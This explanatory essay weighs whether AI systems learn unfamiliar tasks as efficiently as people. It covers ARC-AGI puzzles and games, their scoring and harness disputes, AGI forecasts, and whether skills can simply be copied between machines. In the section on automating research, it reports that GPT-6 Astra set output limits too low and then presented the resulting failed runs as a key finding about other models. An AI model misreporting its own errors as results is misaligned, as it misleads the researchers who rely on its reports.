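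HOST's test tasks are more likely to be new, since Chen and colleagues chose tasks whose skills they describe as absent from the training data. But two tasks with different names can require nearly the same movement. A robot that has learned to turn a knob has learned most of the movement needed to unscrew a lid, and with 229 training tasks, many of the 50 new ones probably closely resembled something the robot had already learned. Measuring how much each test movement differed from the most similar one in training would help show how new the tasks were.

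The most convincing candidates are in S1's videos. Skild AI says that S1 had never trained on flipping a pancake or digging a hole in soil for a plant, and neither task is much like picking things up and putting them down. Batter and soil also behave differently from solid objects. But the company chose the examples and supplied the account of the training data, so outsiders still need to test this, and the videos are a good reason to do so. Patel and colleagues conclude that the field still needs a benchmark with entirely new kinds of tabletop movement, which their own doesn't contain.

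A video also leaves out how hard the demonstrator pressed or pulled, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. This hardly matters for putting tape in a drawer, but matters a great deal for tying the tape up with string. To get the tension right, a robot might have to feel its way as Li and Brock's robot does, or practise as ReGIL does. An hour of practice is still very short by the standards of robotics, and a person who had just watched somebody tie a new knot would probably want a few minutes of practice too.

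## Can AI systems work out unfamiliar rules as efficiently as people?

In unfamiliar puzzle games with fixed rules, the best AI systems of late 2026 usually need fewer moves than a typical person, though they compute a great deal between moves. In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on the same games. The games are part of ARC-AGI, a series of tests François Chollet began in 2019 with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Its designers invent the tasks and keep those used for official scores secret, so they have much more control over how new a task is than researchers who test robots on household chores.

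### Grid puzzles with a few examples

Versions 1 and 2 of the ARC-AGI benchmark consist of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then gets a new grid and has to apply the rule to it, with every cell correct.

Suppose the first example shows a solid blue square and a red ring on a black background. In the result, only the inside of the ring has turned yellow. The second example has two green rings of different sizes and a straight line, and both rings turn yellow inside. The new grid contains one complete ring and one with a gap. "Fill the middle of every ring" and "fill every area that is completely enclosed" both fit the examples, but they give different answers for the ring with the gap. A third example with a broken ring would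 show which rule is correct. Random guessing would almost certainly fail, because even a 10 by 10 grid has 10^100 possible colourings.

The puzzles rely on early-childhood knowledge, such as the facts that objects hold together and that shapes have an inside and an outside. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from version 1 and about 300 seconds for one from version 2, which came out in March 2025. Each version 2 puzzle combines several rules. A harder form of the ring puzzle might have a key in one corner that pairs each outline colour with a fill colour, and the filled rings might then drop to the bottom of the grid.

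Language models' scores on version 1 rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, but Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase". By November 2026 ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on version 1 and 95.8% on version 2.

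### How the contest entries work

Entries in the foundation's yearly contest have to run offline on limited hardware, so nobody can simply send the puzzles to a large commercial model. These are the best scores on the contests' hidden puzzles:

| Year | Version | Best score | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | about 20% | Trying combinations of hand-written operations |
| 2024 | 1 | 53.5% | Test-time training |
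| 2025 | 2 | 24% | Computer-generated practice puzzles and test-time training |
| 2026 | 2 | 91.25% | – |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in 2026 and that four teams passed the 85% mark that unlocked the grand prize. All the winning solutions are open source.

Simon Frieder's entry scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, using four graphics cards for twelve hours. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how several copies of a language model work on a puzzle separately. Each copy writes a short program meant to turn the first grid of every pair into the second, then tests it. Another agent inspects the results and revises the proposed answers.

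For the ring puzzle, a copy might write a program that fills the middle cell of every ring. This works on a small ring but leaves most of a larger one black, so the program fails the test and the model can write a better one. ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop" because so many systems relied on such cycles. The system can test each program against the examples, so nobody has to tell it whether it is right. But if no example has a broken ring, both of the rules above pass, and the system has to use its prior to choose between them.

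Frieder's open model has 176 billion weights and had to be compressed to fit the hardware. Its success doesn't show how much a system can learn from a few examples alone, because the model could already program, among many other things.

### Small models trained from scratch

Some researchers remove most of this stored knowledge by starting from random weights. In Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a small network trains for an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It learns from about 1,000 puzzles, including the examples from the test puzzles but not their answers.

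All the puzzles share the network's main weights, and each puzzle also has its own list of numbers. Training adjusts both until the network reproduces the examples. For the ring puzzle, the list might represent "fill enclosed areas with yellow", while the shared weights hold the more widely useful ability to find enclosed areas. Baxter's theory describes the same arrangement, in which many tasks share the work of learning common features.

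ARC Prize gave its main paper award for 2025 to another small network, the Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly revises its own answer. CompressARC, an even smaller network, is not trained before it is given a puzzle. It learns each puzzle separately by looking for the most compact description of the grids, which strongly favors simple rules. Case and Danger (2026) used no neural networks in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their system, AlexNot, searches for short programs that fit the examples, guided by hand-written detectors for things such as objects.

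| System | Size | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 weights | 20% | – |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million weights | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's network | Small | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot | No neural network | – | 13% |
| Network trained from scratch, on the 2026 contest's public leaderboard | 76 million weights | – | 36% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. Still, a network trained without any text can solve nearly half of a set of version 1 puzzles, while GPT-4o, despite all its knowledge, could solve hardly any. The score in the last row is higher than the 24% that won in 2025 with a network of four billion weights.

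Researchers can learn more about learning ability from these systems than from GPT-6.2's 95.8%, because they know nearly everything that went into them. But the systems still depend on some prior knowledge. Vakde notes that the training puzzles contain every concept the test puzzles need. People also chose how the networks represent positions on a grid, and wrote AlexNot's detectors. The systems can only solve ARC puzzles, so they are narrow even when they learn efficiently.

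### Games without instructions

Version 3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the coloured shapes are or how to win. A model learns from the prompt only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to send its moves.

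Suppose the screen shows a blue block, some grey walls and a striped square. The player presses a key and the block slides right until it hits a wall. Another key makes it slide up. The player guesses that the block should reach the striped square, gets it there, and nothing happens. On the second attempt, the block slides over a small white mark on its way to the square and turns striped, and this time the level ends. The next level adds a second block that moves in the opposite direction.

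The player has to produce examples by acting, rather than being given them as in a grid puzzle, and also has to guess the goal. The foundation divides this task into exploring, building a model of how the game works, choosing a goal and planning how to reach it. The first level is deliberately easy so that it can serve as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

To make the games new, the designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate programs. Apart from the tutorial levels, random play was not supposed to solve a level more than once in 10,000 attempts.

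The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration. It uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for the contest. The set for commercial models is called "semi-private" because testing exposes the games to the companies' computers. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and share few rules with them.

### How the scoring works

A player's score depends on how many actions it needs, compared with people who met the game for the first time. For each level:

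level score = (human baseline / actions taken)², up to a maximum of 115%

If the human baseline is 20 actions, the scores are:

| Actions taken | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | (20/16)² = 156%, above the maximum | 115% |
| 20 | (20/20)² | 100% |
| 25 | (20/25)² | 64% |
| 40 | (20/40)² | 25% |
| 100 | (20/100)² | 4% |
| More than 100 | The test stops the attempt | 0% |

Squaring the ratio lowers the scores of systems that try everything until something works. The formula in the foundation's paper caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a score of up to 132%, but the paper's explanation gives a maximum of 115%.

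Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the sixth counts six times as much as the first and makes up 6/21, or 29%, of the game's score. A player can't score more than the weighted share of levels it has completed, so one that stops after five levels gets at most 15/21, or 71%. The overall score is the average across all games.

Scores depend on how the human baseline is defined. The foundation originally used the second-best player on each level, but a lucky early choice could set a standard that nobody could reach by reasoning. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline is now the median number of actions among people who completed the level. If five people finished a level in 12, 15, 20, 26 and 40 actions, the baseline would move from 15 to 20. A model that took 20 actions would have scored 56% under the old rule and now scores 100%.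 The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level would not spoil the score for an otherwise excellent game. According to the foundation, the two changes together altered scores by about half a percentage point. Both were in place by April 2026, before any model did well, so they don't explain the later results.

A score of 100% is well above what an average person gets. The foundation says that people can solve all of the games, using the criterion that at least two people finished each one. In the published records for the 25 public games, players completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In one game, 12 of 14 players failed to finish. People who never finish a level don't affect its baseline, but they get no points for it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates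 that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, the best of four leading models was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.5% on the semi-private games. Newer models did no better that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose very quickly:

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | With the company's own memory features |
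|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The list of results does not give the harness for Fable's 97.7%, but it shows the higher of the two scores for the other recent models, so Fable's score almost certainly belongs in the last column. Not every model scored high, even in the autumn. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78% on version 2 but only 6% on version 3 in October.

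Opus 5 already played differently from earlier models. In The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the ARC Prize team attributes its lead to stronger logical reasoning and says it translated tasks into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra did this more thoroughly. In one game with adjustable coloured mechanisms, it invented its own notation and wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", in which 8 and 10 are colours.

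With its reasoning kept between moves, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as people or better. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

Scores in the version 3 contest also rose quickly. The winning network in a 2025 preview contest, which had only three hidden games, scored 12.58%. It learned to predict which actions would change the screen, then explored as widely as it could. The 2026 winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, though the grand prize for this version remains unclaimed.

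Frieder's entry reached 75.56% on that contest's public leaderboard by testing its guesses with a few actions and recording the results. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code in files that it can read later. Its weights do not change during play, except that one version switched after six hours to a different set trained beforehand. Nearly everything it learns about a game therefore goes into its input and notes, which is good evidence that these can be enough for learning a new game, at least within a session.

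### Is it the model or the harness?

GPT-6.2 Astra's scores of 70.3% and 100% come from the same model playing the same games. Only the harness is different.

OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its earlier moves and any brief notes it had written, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 screens, and some levels need more moves than that.

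OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises the older part of a long record. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, Chollet replied that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue" but is acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both kinds of result. It still argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which provides all the necessary information and lets the model decide what to write down.

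OpenAI's settings seem fairer for comparing models with people, because human players remember their thoughts from one key press to the next. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, and it also tests whether a model can tell what it will need to remember. Astra's results suggest that keeping the private reasoning is only part of the advantage of OpenAI's settings. With reasoning switched off, there should have been little or none to keep, yet Astra's score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with OpenAI's features. Much of that gain probably came from better handling of the long record.

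Other harnesses give a model more than a memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It directs a model to write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games in July, although the designers reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

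The foundation doesn't count such results as progress towards AGI, because people supplied part of the method and may have adapted it to games they had seen. For example, the designers of an earlier harness from Duke University had worked with three of the public games. Their harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a further game the model scored 0% with or without it.

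Harnesses cannot explain most of the progress since March, because the best score under the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 81.2%. Astra also later did, largely unprompted, what Schema had called for. When researchers gave it a place to run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added separate programs for combat and moving patrols as it encountered them, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

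### Few moves, but a lot of thinking

The score counts only actions that affect the game. A model can consider thousands of possible moves, or write a program that does so, before it makes one. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished. It also estimates that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game.

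On the evidence so far, the general systems that need fewer moves than people to learn also use far more energy than people do. Frieder's entry ran for only nine hours on one graphics card, but it was built for the contest, whereas Astra is a general model. Computation could still become much cheaper.

Whether computation between moves matters depends on what one wants to measure. Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for a learner's prior knowledge and experience but not its computation, and by that standard the number of moves is a sensible measure of experience. It is also the right measure for a laboratory that can run only ten experiments, or a robot that breaks something whenever it guesses wrong. But the games allow unlimited time between moves, so the number of moves is less informative about skills such as flipping a pancake, which leave no time to stop and write a simulation.

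The comparison may also make people look less efficient than they are. The foundation paid its testers to finish games, with no bonus for using fewer moves. Pressing a key to see what happens takes a second, while working out the result in advance may take a minute, so it made sense for testers to press the key. Models were not told about the scoring either, but a company may have trained its model to think for a long time before acting. Testers would probably have used fewer moves if each one had reduced their pay, though nobody knows whether they would have matched Astra.

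### Had the models practised on similar games?

A model can't have memorised games it has never seen, but it could have trained on many similar ones. The foundation believes this happened with versions 1 and 2, intentionally or not. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. The test puzzles are then new to the model, but of a familiar kind.

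As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, whose reasoning on one version 2 puzzle referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. These are ARC's usual codes, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours. This shows that the model knew the format well, but not how much that knowledge helped with the answer.

Companies could do the same with small video games, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data of GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2 to check. A model trained on thousands of such games would treat the first level as easy, look for matching shapes, and try each key once. It would still have to discover each game's own rules. In Chollet's terms, its priors would be stronger, so each success would be weaker evidence of intelligence. This would be meta-learning, and a useful achievement, but the skill might not transfer to other kinds of tasks.

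Success on one version of ARC-AGI has not always carried over to the next. GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on version 1, 92.5% on version 2 and only 7.8% on version 3. The harness accounts for part of the drop, but even with OpenAI's own settings, the model scored 38.3% on the easier public games. Its ability to infer rules from given examples was evidently not enough for version 3, where it had to find them by experiment.

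There is some evidence that the newer ability is broader. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. However, the game is a sequel, so the model could have read a lot about its predecessor. In Epoch AI's tests, most leading models improved only modestly with practice at the board game Earthborne Rangers. Current models are much better at learning the rules of a small game in one sitting than at improving at a long one over several days, and these seem to be different skills.

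### Why ARC Prize does not call this AGI

The foundation called Astra's result "a major milestone" and a step towards generalisation, but did not claim that Astra is AGI. It had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its main reason is that the games are a small, closed world. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each game has a definite goal set by its designers.

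Those features make learning much easier. If a key moves the block right once, it will do so every time, so one observation can be enough to learn what the key does. A nurse who tries a new way of calming a patient, or a manager who changes a price, learns much less from one attempt, because the outcome also depends on chance and on what other people do. Nobody can write a short program that perfectly models a hospital ward, as is possible for an ARC game.

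The foundation describes the gap between AI and human intelligence as a moving target that requires new tests. One could object that it raises the standard whenever a machine meets it, but this is reasonable because its definition of AGI covers every skill a human can acquire. A low score is evidence against AGI, since a system that fails at games ordinary people can learn clearly lacks some human ability. However, no single version of the test can confirm that AGI has arrived, because a high score on one family of skills is little evidence of the rest.

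The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It targets what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones. In September they were also considering how to test whether an AI system can improve itself. Invention and self-improvement will both be harder to score than a game, because counting moves towards a goal requires a goal set in advance.

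## Is general, fast learning near?

AI systems could match people at most mental work within a few years and still learn less efficiently than people do. The heads of the large AI companies mostly predict broad ability, while their best-known critics mostly write about how poorly machines learn. Both could be right if developers can train a system on so many tasks in advance that it seldom has to learn a new one.

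### What Hassabis and Legg expect

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shortened his forecast for AGI during 2026. In April he thought there was a very good chance of it within five years, in June he said three to five years, and in October he said two to three, which means late 2028 to late 2029 (澎湃新闻, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, 2026). The report, from the Shanghai news site The Paper, links the change partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company he also runs. The company's software is specialised, so its success is weak evidence that general learning is close.

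Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, including original thought. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, reports that he regards high scores on fixed sets of questions as narrow optimisation. He has instead proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on what scientists knew in 1901 and see whether it could produce Einstein's 1905 papers. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes a version in which the cut-off is 1911 and the system has to derive general relativity.

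Either version of the Einstein Test would test efficient learning as well as originality, because everything printed by then is a small fraction of the text that current models train on. Nearly everyone who has ever lived would also fail the test, so a system could fail it and still learn new tasks as well as an ordinary person.

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, uses a lower standard. He defines "Minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do. On 25 November 2026, he gave a 65% chance of it arriving before 2028. His date is earlier than Hassabis's, but they hardly disagree, since AI should match a typical adult before it matches Einstein.

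Legg's forecast predates the latest models. In 2011 he wrote on his blog that he expected human-level AI around 2028, at a time when few researchers would name a date that close. He deserves credit for this, although it's too early to tell whether he was right. In a December 2025 interview he named continual learning as a remaining weakness. For Minimal AGI to arrive before 2028, developers have about 13 months to fix that weakness or show that good notes make up for it.

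### How much the fall of the tests proves

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looks back at a case for short timelines that he made in March 2025. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning before an answer, and software that lets models act as agents. So far they have. As an argument about learning, the case from recent progress goes roughly like this:

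1. AI systems have quickly mastered tests made up of unfamiliar problems.
2. Earlier systems fell short of general intelligence mainly because they could not cope with unfamiliar problems.
3. The methods behind this progress will also work on unfamiliar problems outside the tests.
4. General, fast learning is therefore near.

AI has clearly made progress. The leading score on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months. Scores on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, rose almost as quickly. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

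Such jumps look more sudden than they are. Todd points out that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Progress can also be measured in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose a model starts at 1% and each new version doubles the odds. Five doublings take it to 24%, and five more take it to 91%. Progress by this measure is steady, but the percentage rises slowly at first and then quickly.

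Measurements of longer tasks show a similar trend. The research group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with 50% success. Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but about every 135 days in 2025. At the faster rate, the horizon grows 6.5-fold in a year rather than 3.3-fold. Most forecasters expected the horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026. Todd reports that it did so in April.

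None of these trends directly measures how fast a system learns. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. But no single model improved that much by playing, as a person might. Instead, developers released better models, and much of the learning happened in the companies' training runs.

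The weakest step in the argument is generalizing from tests to all other tasks. Most tests, like the ARC games, have clear rules and a score, so success on them supports forecasts about similar problems much more than forecasts about nursing or management.

### Could AI find a better way to learn?

Trends could also change if AI systems take over AI research. Humans learn a language from far fewer words than any current model uses, so a physical system can learn that efficiently. If a better learning method exists and AI speeds up the search for it, the gap could close much sooner than past progress suggests.

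There is good evidence that AI speeds up research. In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. When GPT-6 Astra came out that September, the newsletter Latent Space reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, considered the model one. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that evaluators said in November that Anthropic's pace had doubled. The same article describes a research system, built on an unreleased Anthropic model, that proved an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computing by its third day.

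The parts of the work that AI doesn't speed up limit the total speed-up. Suppose a research project spends half its time on thinking and programming, and the other half waiting for experiments to run on expensive chips. If AI makes the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its original time, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the thinking and programming were instant, the project would be only twice as fast.

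Learning efficiency is a convenient target for automated research, since a computer can count how many examples a method needs to reach a given score. An AI system could try thousands of methods on small networks without needing a person to judge which was best. But methods that help small networks often fail to help large ones, and testing on large networks is slow and expensive.

Research also requires judgement about what a result means. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra, when tested, ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who made that mistake while comparing learning methods might reject the best one.

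Automated research is a good reason to take seriously the possibility that learning will improve suddenly. We can't predict when that would happen, because nobody knows how many new ideas are missing or how large an experiment each one needs.

### The claim that AGI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued in the magazine *Noema* in October 2023 that AGI had already arrived. Their argument is that:

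1. A system is general if it can do a wide variety of tasks, including ones its makers did not plan for.
2. Language models can discuss almost any subject, carry out many kinds of tasks, work in many languages, and follow new instructions and examples in a prompt.
3. Language models are therefore general, even though they make many mistakes.

They compared the models of 2023 with ENIAC, the American computer completed in 1945. ENIAC was slow and hard to program, but it was a general-purpose computer, and later ones were better machines of the same kind.

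In-context learning does support this. A model that can convert dates into an office's own format after one example is doing something its makers never planned. The comparison with ENIAC is less convincing. Mathematicians can prove that a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can run any program written for it. Nobody has proved that a language model can learn any task it is shown, and the models of 2023 failed at nearly all of the grid puzzles that ordinary people could solve.

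In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego made a similar case in a comment in *Nature*. They argued that general intelligence means having enough breadth and depth of ability, and that it does not require perfection, mastery of every subject or a mind that works like a human one. No person can do everything that people can do, so it would be unfair to demand this of a machine.

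Their argument is right about perfection. People who describe a colleague as intelligent rarely ask how many textbooks she needed, but they do expect her to be able to take over an unfamiliar project and become good at it within a few months. Present ability is a fairly reliable sign of the ability to learn in people, but much less so in machines, since a company may have trained a model on huge amounts of material for exactly the skills it displays.

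OpenAI's own announcement was vaguer. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", though he also thinks it "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era has begun. AGI used to have consequences under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but Brockman says it no longer does. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, which seems fair in this case, since Brockman offers no test for it.

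The business professor Ethan Mollick called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning that it is excellent at some things and poor at others that seem no harder (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). This describes current models well, but it doesn't settle whether their weaknesses are small gaps or signs that something important is missing.

### Sutskever's claim that models generalise badly

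Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks something important is missing from current AI models. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and estimated that a system that could learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

Sutskever began by asking why models did extremely well on hard tests but made elementary mistakes in ordinary use. A coding assistant might fix one bug and introduce another, then bring back the first when the user pointed out the second. He compared such a model to a student who had practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique. Most people would expect a student who also did well, but after only 100 hours of practice, to have the better career, because that student's success depends less on having seen similar problems.

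He argues that models' test scores come from huge amounts of practice on similar problems, and that more of this practice does little to help them handle different ones. He concludes that researchers need a new idea about how to make machines generalise.

The results of 2026 count against part of this. In November 2025 it was reasonable to doubt that more of the usual training would let a model discover the rules of a game by experiment. A year later, several companies had models that could. Some of these companies may have used new, unpublished ideas, but the improvement came much faster than one would expect if generalisation had stalled.

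Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty telling what its user wants. This is one writer's judgement, though he says that most of the feedback he has seen is also negative. Such a weakness would matter for learning from a demonstration, because the learner has to work out which details the demonstrator cares about. A learner that is poor at guessing intentions will need more demonstrations or a lot of explanation, even if it is brilliant at geometry.

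Sutskever's main claim compares models with people, so high scores alone cannot refute it. Models now compare well with people in the ARC games, which count moves, but people are still better at driving a car or learning a job.

### LeCun and Marcus on missing ingredients

Yann LeCun argues that an intelligent system needs a model of the world that predicts the results of its actions, a lasting memory, and the ability to reason and plan. He thinks that predicting the next word does not provide these, so larger language models will not reach human-level intelligence. In January 2025 he predicted that something better would replace the existing type of language model within three to five years.

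LeCun favours an alternative that learns mostly from video without trying to predict every pixel. In a film of a car approaching a junction, nobody can predict how each leaf on the trees will move, and a system that tries to will waste most of its computation. LeCun's design turns the video into a shorter description, which might include the car's position and speed but leave out the leaves, and learns to predict the next description. Such a system could in principle learn how the world behaves by watching it, and would then need few demonstrations of any particular task.

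LeCun's list has held up better than his claim about language models. World models seem to help, since HOST learned from single videos much more reliably when it predicted what its cameras would see. But HOST was built on a video generator, which is a poor starting point by LeCun's argument. GPT-6 Astra, a language model, wrote programs that simulated the games it was playing and corrected them when their predictions failed. So language models can build some world models themselves. Lasting memory is the item on his list where they have improved least.

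The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable when a problem differs from their training data. He thinks they need to be combined with symbolic methods, in which a program manipulates explicit rules and variables. For example, the rule "double the number" works for both 7 and 7 billion, but a network that learned to double small numbers from examples may fail on large ones.

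Marcus has a poor record of predicting how soon AI would make progress in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress that followed. According to Todd, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In September 2026 AI appears to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

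AI systems did some of this work in a way that is closer to Marcus's own proposals. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) describes a 1,147-page AI proof in the mathematics of particle physics. There is also a version in the proof-checking language Lean, and physicists appointed by OpenAI have affirmed it. Lean is a symbolic program that accepts a step only if it follows from explicit rules. A network that writes proofs and a symbolic program that rejects invalid ones form a hybrid system, even if all the ideas come from the network.

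Many AI researchers shared these doubts about scaling. A March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 475 researchers whether scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI, and 76% called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" (Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). It is now hard to judge whether they were right, because developers have added new training methods, longer reasoning and better memory as well as scaling up their systems. People can reasonably disagree about whether the result is still the "current approach" of early 2025.

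### Copying a skill instead of learning it quickly

Slow learning may not matter much if only one machine has to do it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has often pointed out that identical digital networks can share what they learn by sharing their weights. People cannot do this. If 10,000 people want to learn accounting, each of them has to study it. Sutskever described a similar possibility in his 2025 interview, with copies of one system learning different jobs and pooling the results. The argument is:

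1. Training gives a system a skill that its owner can copy at almost no cost.
2. A company can therefore spend a great deal on teaching each skill once.
3. Most useful work consists of skills that many people use.
4. AI can therefore do most useful work without learning as efficiently as people.

An AI system's average cost per job is T/n + r, where T is the cost of teaching it the skill, n is the number of jobs that use the skill, and r is the cost of running the system once. If a person charges h per job, the system is cheaper when n is more than T / (h − r). If teaching the skill costs $5 million, a person charges $50 and the system costs $1 to run, the system becomes cheaper after about 102,000 jobs. A company that prepares standard tax returns could pass that number in one season, but a factory with an unusual machine that breaks down twice a year would never reach it.

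How much work consists of common skills is therefore the important question, and nobody has measured it well. As an illustration, suppose the economy contains a million kinds of task, and the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the most common, the hundredth a hundredth as frequent, and so on:

| Skills taught in advance | Share of all tasks covered |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
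| 100,000 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

A system with 1,000 skills could do about half of all tasks, which would transform the economy. But covering the last 16% of tasks takes nine times as many skills as covering the first 84%. Most jobs also combine several kinds of task. If a job consists of 20 tasks drawn at random from this mix, a system with 100,000 skills could do all 20 only about 3% of the time. The rest of the time, a person would have to step in or the system would have to learn something new.

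Copying a system also doesn't help if developers cannot teach the first copy the skill. Privacy keeps most recordings of psychotherapy out of training data, for example, and many business negotiations leave no record. A company could let each copy learn from the clients it meets and combine what the copies learn, but patients might refuse, and what a copy learns from one patient may mislead it with another.

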